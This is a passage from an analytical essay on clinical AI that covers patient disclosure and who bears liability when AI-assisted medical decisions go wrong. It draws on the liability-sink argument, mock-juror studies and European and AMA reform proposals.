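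A doctor who reads an AI draft of treatment advice and sends it on would therefore have to disclose the use of AI to the patient under the rules in Italy and probably Texas, but not in California. California's exemption for reviewed drafts depends on review catching mistakes. The experiments on reliance suggest that review often misses them, although the exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts.

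### Little time, and "how does it work?"

Telling patients about a tool takes up some of the time it saves. If a visit's note takes five minutes to write and a scribe cuts that by 30%, as the Dutch cardiologists found, the clinician saves a minute and a half. A one-minute explanation at every visit would use up two thirds of that, but a single sentence takes only ten seconds. For tools that run throughout the hospital, a notice or leaflet can provide most of the explanation, with staff ready to answer questions. None of Hatherley's objections would justify giving a false answer to a patient who asks.

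Clinicians dread being asked how the model works, because nobody can say how a neural network reached a particular output. Few patients seem to want that explanation. One patient in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of cardiac care, asked for reassurance that the technology was safe, worked and had been certified. A radiologist could tell a patient that the software marks suspicious areas on scans, that it misses some cancers and marks many harmless spots, and that she examined this scan herself and agrees with the software's result.

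A clinician needs local figures to tell a patient how often the tool is right. If the hospital has never collected them, the clinician has to admit that nobody knows how often it is right there. Doctors who consult a chatbot on their own phones are in a worse position, because telling the patient also reveals that they use a tool the hospital hasn't approved.

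## Accountability and liability: who answers when a decision goes wrong

A patient harmed after a clinician used a model will want someone to answer for it. *Accountability* means having to explain and justify a decision to the patient, the profession or an employer. *Liability* is the narrower legal duty to pay for the harm. The two can fall on different parties. If a doctor in an English NHS hospital negligently harms a patient, the trust pays the compensation, but the doctor has to face the family, the internal investigation and sometimes the professional regulator. A reform that changed who pays would leave much of the doctor's accountability unchanged.

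### The liability-sink argument

In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians could end up absorbing legal blame the way a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".

1. Liability for a harm should follow control over what caused it and understanding of how it came about.
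2. Clinicians have little control over how a tool is built and installed, and they can't see how it reached its recommendation.
3. Negligence law still makes the clinician the easiest party to sue.
4. Clinicians will therefore absorb liability that developers and the organisations that buy the tools ought to share.

The argument concerns a common design in which software uses the patient's electronic data to recommend something, such as starting insulin, and the clinician either accepts the recommendation or makes a different decision. Companies have a commercial reason to build tools this way because regulators approve software that supports a decision faster and more cheaply than software that makes a diagnosis. NHS guidance in England also requires a professional to take the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

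The principle that liability should follow control is sound for deciding who is to blame, but less convincing for deciding who should pay. An employer pays for an employee's negligence even if it trained and supervised that person well, partly because it can afford to and partly because paying gives it a reason to prevent the next mistake. These reasons also favour making developers and hospitals pay, whether or not liability should follow control. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) relies on these reasons. The organisation, which helps doctors defend negligence claims, argues that making the party in control pay has led to safer drugs, aircraft and medical devices, though it gives no figures.

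Clinicians formally have complete control because they can reject any recommendation. Lawton and colleagues compare this to the control a driver has over a self-driving car. In many collisions, Tesla's Autopilot handed control back less than a second before impact, and in countries where liability depends on fault, including Britain, the driver would probably still be liable. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a GP reviewing a dose has minutes. But automation bias means that a GP with enough time may still not check the dose properly, and the right to reject a recommendation is less useful to clinicians who have no good way to tell when they should.

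### Doctors already answer for tests they can't inspect

Critics of the present law want liability for AI to be divided roughly as it is for blood tests, which doctors act on every day without being able to inspect the chemistry. If a laboratory mixes up two samples and reports a low potassium level for a patient whose level is normal, and a doctor prescribes potassium, the organisation that runs the laboratory answers for the mix-up. The doctor answers only for how she used the result, for instance if it was so odd that a careful doctor would have repeated the test. The comparison therefore supports Lawton's liability-sink argument, despite the obvious objection that nobody calls doctors liability sinks for acting on blood tests.

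A laboratory checks its machines against samples of known content, so it can usually detect a faulty machine and tell doctors how far to rely on a result. Few hospitals have comparable figures on the reliability of their AI models. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a clinician who doesn't know that a diabetes tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the hospital gave her accuracy figures for each group, it would be fairer to hold her responsible for relying on the tool for a patient from one of those backgrounds.

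Clinicians often don't understand their tools because developers and hospitals haven't told them enough, and this can change.

### Tools that inform and tools that recommend

Lawton and colleagues also want different tools. They describe two alternatives to the usual design, and the insulin decision shows how each would work.

| Design | What the tool provides | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
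| Recommends | "Start insulin" | Accepts the advice or replaces it |
| Informs | Predicted blood results and heart attack risk under each treatment | Discusses the predictions with the patient, and they decide |
| Converses | Asks the patient about worries such as starting insulin, and explains its advice to patient and clinician | Joins a three-way discussion and makes the final decision |

In the usual design, the patient's wishes enter the decision only when the clinician overrides the software. In the other two, the clinician combines evidence with the patient's wishes, as doctors have always done. Lawton and colleagues compare the informing design to the automatic analysis that ECG machines print, which doctors use without seeing how it works. They argue that clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they have made themselves, but they don't claim that either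 alternative removes that liability.

This argument supports the designs on other grounds, such as respect for patients, but it is weaker as an answer to the liability problem. A tool that informs can easily become one that recommends, as a sepsis score does once the hospital attaches a protocol to it. An informing tool can also be wrong in ways a clinician can't see. To predict a patient's heart attack risk with and without insulin, a model has to learn what insulin does from records in which doctors chose who got it. Those choices can distort insulin's apparent effect, much as asthma appeared to protect patients in the pneumonia records. When a tool talks to patients, the clinician may not hear what it tells them, and nobody has settled who is responsible for what it says.

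Most image-reading software also informs the radiologist, marking an area or suggesting a diagnosis but leaving the report to them. In one of Medical Protection's two hypothetical cases, software finds nothing wrong on the chest X-ray of a 64-year-old man with a cough. The radiologist, reassured, reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. The radiologist faces a claim even though the software made no recommendation.

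### Why the clinician is the easiest party to sue

A patient who claims negligence in England has to show that the clinician did something no responsible body of clinicians would have accepted as proper, and that this caused the harm. American courts traditionally asked whether the physician had used the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that some now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done.

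In a product liability claim, the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. The patient does have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is hard enough with a hip implant. In the UK it is harder still with a model, for several reasons that Lawton and colleagues set out:

- The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to count software as a product unless it comes with hardware, so the same model might be a product inside an ECG machine and not when a hospital downloads it.
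- Courts judge a product by its state when the maker supplied it, so an update that introduced the fault may not count.
- A maker can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given what science knew at the time.
- Showing why an opaque model went wrong takes expensive experts.

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all.

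A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than a claim against the developer, and the doctor's employer will be able to pay. Patients can also sue a hospital directly, for example for failing to train its staff. A British clinician who loses can in theory ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 Act, but would have to prove that the developer was also liable, and the contract may rule out a contribution.

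A doctor may be easy to sue but unlikely to lose. If she reasonably relied on a well-tested tool, she may not have been negligent, and the claim should then fail. If the patient can't win against the developer either, the patient gets no compensation. Lawton and Medical Protection focus on the harm to clinicians, but current British law may be at least as hard on patients.

Very few such claims have reached a court. Medical Protection describes its cases as hypothetical and says it may be years before the volume of claims is clear. Lawsuits over earlier imaging technologies also took years to appear in Cook County, Illinois. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the radiologist Leonard Berlin found that the first lawsuit there came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

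Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that a family's wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities reached Alabama's Supreme Court. The developer was not liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. On that account, a contract term that no patient would see helped decide a patient's case, which is what Lawton and colleagues fear. Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, an academic at the University of California, Davis, who sees American courts moving the other way and finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But Hilbert was describing AI in general, and a single Alabama case does not establish a trend either.

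### One prescription, four outcomes

Clinicians often say they can get into trouble both for following a tool and for ignoring it. Medical Protection's other hypothetical case is a good test of this. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an irregular heartbeat. Too little leaves her at risk of a stroke, and too much can make her bleed. She has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting, which have settled. Based on her latest blood tests, software recommends a higher dose. Her GP can follow the recommendation or keep the dose as it is, and the software can be right or wrong.

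| | The higher dose was right | The higher dose was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GP follows the software | The patient stays well | She bleeds, needs surgery and intensive care, and sues the GP for raising the dose |
| GP overrides the software | She has a stroke and sues the GP for ignoring the software | The patient stays well |

Medical Protection describes the top right outcome. The GP can face a claim in two of the four outcomes, one where the GP followed the software and one where the GP overrode it. In the other two no claim follows, so nobody learns that the GP made a good decision. In the earlier example of 100 scans, a clinician overrode nine wrong outputs, and none of those nine patients would know. The ten right outputs she overrode and the six wrong ones she followed could each lead to a complaint. Complaints against a clinician are therefore a poor measure of how well she uses a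 tool.

GPs already face this bind when they take a specialist's advice by phone. Harm alone does not make the GP negligent in either of the bad outcomes. In the warfarin case, the software had the blood tests, but the GP also knew about the vomiting, which can change how strongly warfarin acts. If most GPs would have held the dose and repeated the test, the GP was careless to follow the software, and it's unclear why the developer should pay for all of the harm. If the illness was trivial and the software miscalculated, the developer is the obvious party to pay.

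The GP's best protection is probably a line in the notes explaining the decision. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, notes that some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images. A lawyer there can easily see that a radiologist dismissed a finding, but not why, unless the radiologist wrote down the reason.

### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have tested the bind by asking members of the public to judge doctors in invented cases. Tobia and colleagues gave American adults a story in which a physician consults an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could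 have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey. Most of those excluded had failed questions that checked whether they understood the story, and including everyone gave similar results.

| AI's recommendation | Physician accepted it | Physician rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Physicians who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. Those who gave the nonstandard dose, five times as large, scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. Following the AI's recommendation raised the score by about 1.2 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised it by only 0.7. People even thought it more reasonable to give the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice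 than to give the standard dose against it.

Legal scholars had warned that the law would discourage doctors from taking unusual advice from AI, but Tobia and colleagues conclude that it may encourage them to take it. This is less welcome for a doctor who believes the tool is wrong, because overriding it looks riskier than following it.

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises the study's design. Each participant read one of five versions and then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The table gives the results for four of the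 versions.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the fifth version, the AI flagged the abnormality, but participants also learned that half of its flags are false. They were less likely to side with the patient than participants who learned only about the flag.

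When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 points higher than with no AI in the brain case and 14 points higher in the cancer case. Bernstein, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, suggests that people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". That may explain part of the increase, but some of the penalty is fair. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had a better chance of finding the bleed than one who had no warning, and could reasonably be expected to look again.

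The AI's agreement did not protect the radiologist much by itself, so it may offer little help to the doctor in the chest X-ray case. Quoting the AI's error rate helped more in the brain scenario, where it cut the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. This makes sense because a bleed missed by software that almost never misses one was probably hard to see. The seven-point drop in the cancer scenario could be due to chance, since each group had only about 130 people. These results give radiologists a self-interested reason to want their hospitals to measure AI error rates locally, so that their lawyers can cite them.

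A second study by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the same brain bleed. The AI flags the scan correctly, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist reads it without the AI and then again with it. Among people who read about the single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the double reading.

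The margin of error on the 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study when the same story involved no AI, so reading twice may have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The radiologist was still at legal risk, since more than half of the participants sided with the patient.

In AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers suggest that reading twice should also reduce automation bias and improve accuracy, though it takes longer. So far, there is better evidence that reading twice impresses jurors than that it prevents errors. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its radiologists should therefore measure whether it finds more bleeds, particularly as it takes up time the software was supposed to save. According to AJMC (2026), nobody has tested whether reading twice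 protects a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

Jurors' reactions could also harm patients who never sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. On the first ward described in the background section, a doctor who was afraid to dismiss any flag would send 95 well patients in every 1,000 for further tests.

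### What vignettes can't show about courts

Researchers use invented cases because most real ones settle privately and the rest take years. The participants in these studies read a short case description and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts for both sides, sees the scan, listens to the radiologist and argues about the verdict. A good lawyer would tell the jury about the AI's false alarms, so the results from participants who were told its error rates may be closer to a real trial than the headline figures. The participants also didn't have to decide whether the error caused the harm, which a patient has to prove.

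Doctors face a further disadvantage in real trials. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Written accounts of a case leave out this hindsight, or at least the image that makes it so strong. An AI mark on the stored image might make it stronger.

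The percentages therefore can't predict how often radiologists would lose in court. The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy because everything else in the story was the same. But they apply mainly to the United States, since judges in England normally decide negligence claims without a jury. The differences may also affect American settlements, because lawyers there negotiate with a jury's likely decision in mind.

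The studies also leave out how often harm occurs. Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance that a court will blame the doctor after a patient is harmed from the chance that the patient is harmed at all. A doctor who is confident that a tool's advice is wrong lowers the chance of harm by overriding it, and this can easily outweigh jurors' preference for doctors who follow AI. Suppose a doctor thinks that following a recommendation is 90% likely to cause serious harm and that overriding it carries a 10% risk of the same harm. Even if jurors were twice as likely to blame her for overriding, doing so would make a successful claim far less likely and her patient far safer.

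### The clinician after an error

Clinicians fear more than being sued. Lawton and colleagues describe those involved in patient safety incidents as "second victims", who can develop depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and can even die by suicide. They often feel responsible even when the system around them is at fault. Fear of lawsuits is also common among clinicians who haven't made a serious error. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than half named this fear as a source of stress.

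Some clinicians recover from a mistake partly by learning from it and changing how they work. Lawton and colleagues fear that AI will take this away, because clinicians could learn little from an error nobody understands except to stop trusting the tool. This is a prediction, and they report no study of clinicians after an AI error.

It also seems too pessimistic, because a team can learn a good deal without knowing why the model failed. In the warfarin case, the practice could search its records for other patients whose dose the software raised soon after a stomach upset, to see whether the case was isolated or part of a dangerous pattern. It could then require a repeat blood test before any increase in such patients. But it would need logs of what the software recommended, and staff at the NHS trust in Nouis's study said its incident investigations left these out. Including them would help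 the next patient, and probably the clinician, without any change in the law.

Lawton and colleagues also expect many clinicians to switch tools off rather than accept the risk. There is little sign of this so far in American figures, since physicians' use of AI has grown quickly while the law has stayed unclear. But few physicians use it for assistive diagnosis, where the liability problem is most serious, possibly in part because they fear lawsuits.

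### Europe's new rules

The European Union has already rewritten its law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date. As Medical Protection explains, it removes most of the obstacles in the British Act:

- Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes with hardware.
- Courts can consider updates and what a system learned after its sale.
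- Importers, online marketplaces and companies that substantially modify a product can be liable as well as its maker.
- Companies can't use contracts to limit or exclude their liability.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, where this is at least probable.

The ban on contractual limits would stop a company in Europe from disclaiming liability in its licence. A company could still argue that its tool only supports doctors and that occasional errors don't make such a tool defective.

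That argument is the main weakness of product liability for AI. Suppose a developer accurately states that its software finds 80 of every 100 cancers. A patient whose cancer it misses has been harmed by an error, but the software performed as promised, and a court may find no defect. The patient would have a better case if the software found only 50 of every 100 cancers at that hospital, but again, somebody would need to have measured this.

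Great Britain does not have to follow the directive, and Medical Protection sees no sign that the government intends to. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers regulate product safety but doesn't settle who is liable when AI causes harm. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product liability, and the medicines regulator is reviewing AI in health care. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply automatically in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient harmed by AI software in Belfast would then have a much clearer claim against the software company than a patient harmed by the same software in Liverpool.

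### Who would pay under each proposal

Medical Protection wants Great Britain to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, following the European model. Developers, manufacturers, importers and distributors would then pay for harm caused by defects, instead of the NHS or clinicians' insurers. The organisation has an interest in this change because it helps its members with negligence claims, but taxpayers have an interest in it too. In both of its hypothetical cases, it wants the developer and the doctor to share liability.

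An earlier set of American Medical Association principles asked for physicians' liability to be limited and to follow current legal approaches (Imaging Technology News, *AMA issues new principles*). On 29 October 2026 the association went further and published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which the buyer typically agrees to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI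 harms patients*).

Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

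Smith and Fotheringham, cited by Lawton and colleagues, argue that it is unfair to focus liability solely on clinicians. They propose pooling the risk through insurance schemes that both clinicians and software companies would pay into.

| Approach | Who pays when a tool's error harms a patient | What the clinician still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever made the final decision answers | The clinician's employer or insurer if the clinician was negligent, otherwise often nobody | Any careless decision, including one to trust the tool |
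| Medical Protection | The developer or supplier if the tool was defective, sometimes jointly with the clinician's side | Careless use of the tool |
| AMA | The developer or vendor, and the hospital or insurer if it required the tool | Use other than as intended |
| Risk pooling | An insurance fund that clinicians and companies pay into | Depends on the scheme's terms |

The case for holding the final decision-maker responsible is stronger than its critics allow. The clinician is the only party who has met the patient, and may know something the software doesn't, like the GP who knew about the vomiting. Responsibility also gives her a reason to check the software's output. Patients can find her, but may never learn which company's model was used. A speaker in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* told physicians that they are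 "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and also called for laws to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

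The weakness of this position is that it gives the developer no reason to fix an error that its product repeats in hundreds of hospitals. Each clinician sees one or two cases and can't detect the pattern, but the company or a large hospital can if it looks.

Other parties also tend to favour rules that place the burden elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, because opaque systems make flaws hard for a hospital to find. But hospitals choose the thresholds and hold the records that show whether patients became ill, so a developer can't monitor a tool in use without their help. AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's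 risk. The FDA's powers cover only software that counts as a medical device, so they leave out much of the AI that clinicians use.

The AMA's liability shield would cover a physician who follows an AI tool and harms a patient, but apparently not one who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong, because no AI product caused that injury. Jurors already seem to judge the second physician more harshly. With the shield, following the tool would nearly always be legally safer for the doctor, even when she suspected it was wrong, which the AMA may not have intended. A law that protected any physician who reviewed the output and recorded a reasonable decision, whether or not she followed the tool, would avoid this problem.

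The effect of the liability shield would also depend on what counts as using a tool "as intended". A vendor's instructions could require physicians to verify every output independently. Whenever a physician missed an error, the tool would then not have been used as intended, and the shield would protect nobody.

It would be fairer to assign liability to whoever could have prevented the particular error. In the warfarin case, the GP should be liable if she ignored the vomiting, and the practice if it had switched off a prompt about recent illness. The developer should be liable if an update had changed the dosing and it told nobody. If the software made one of the rare errors that everybody knew to expect, no one is at fault, and a pooled fund is the only one of these approaches that would reliably compensate the patient. The fund would also need to charge higher premiums to companies whose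 tools cause more harm, or it would remove their incentive to improve them.

None of this helps much with the chatbots doctors use on their own phones. No hospital required the doctor to use one, chose its settings or tested it, and the company may say in its terms that the product is not for medical decisions. A doctor who acts on its advice made those choices herself, so it seems right that she should answer for them.
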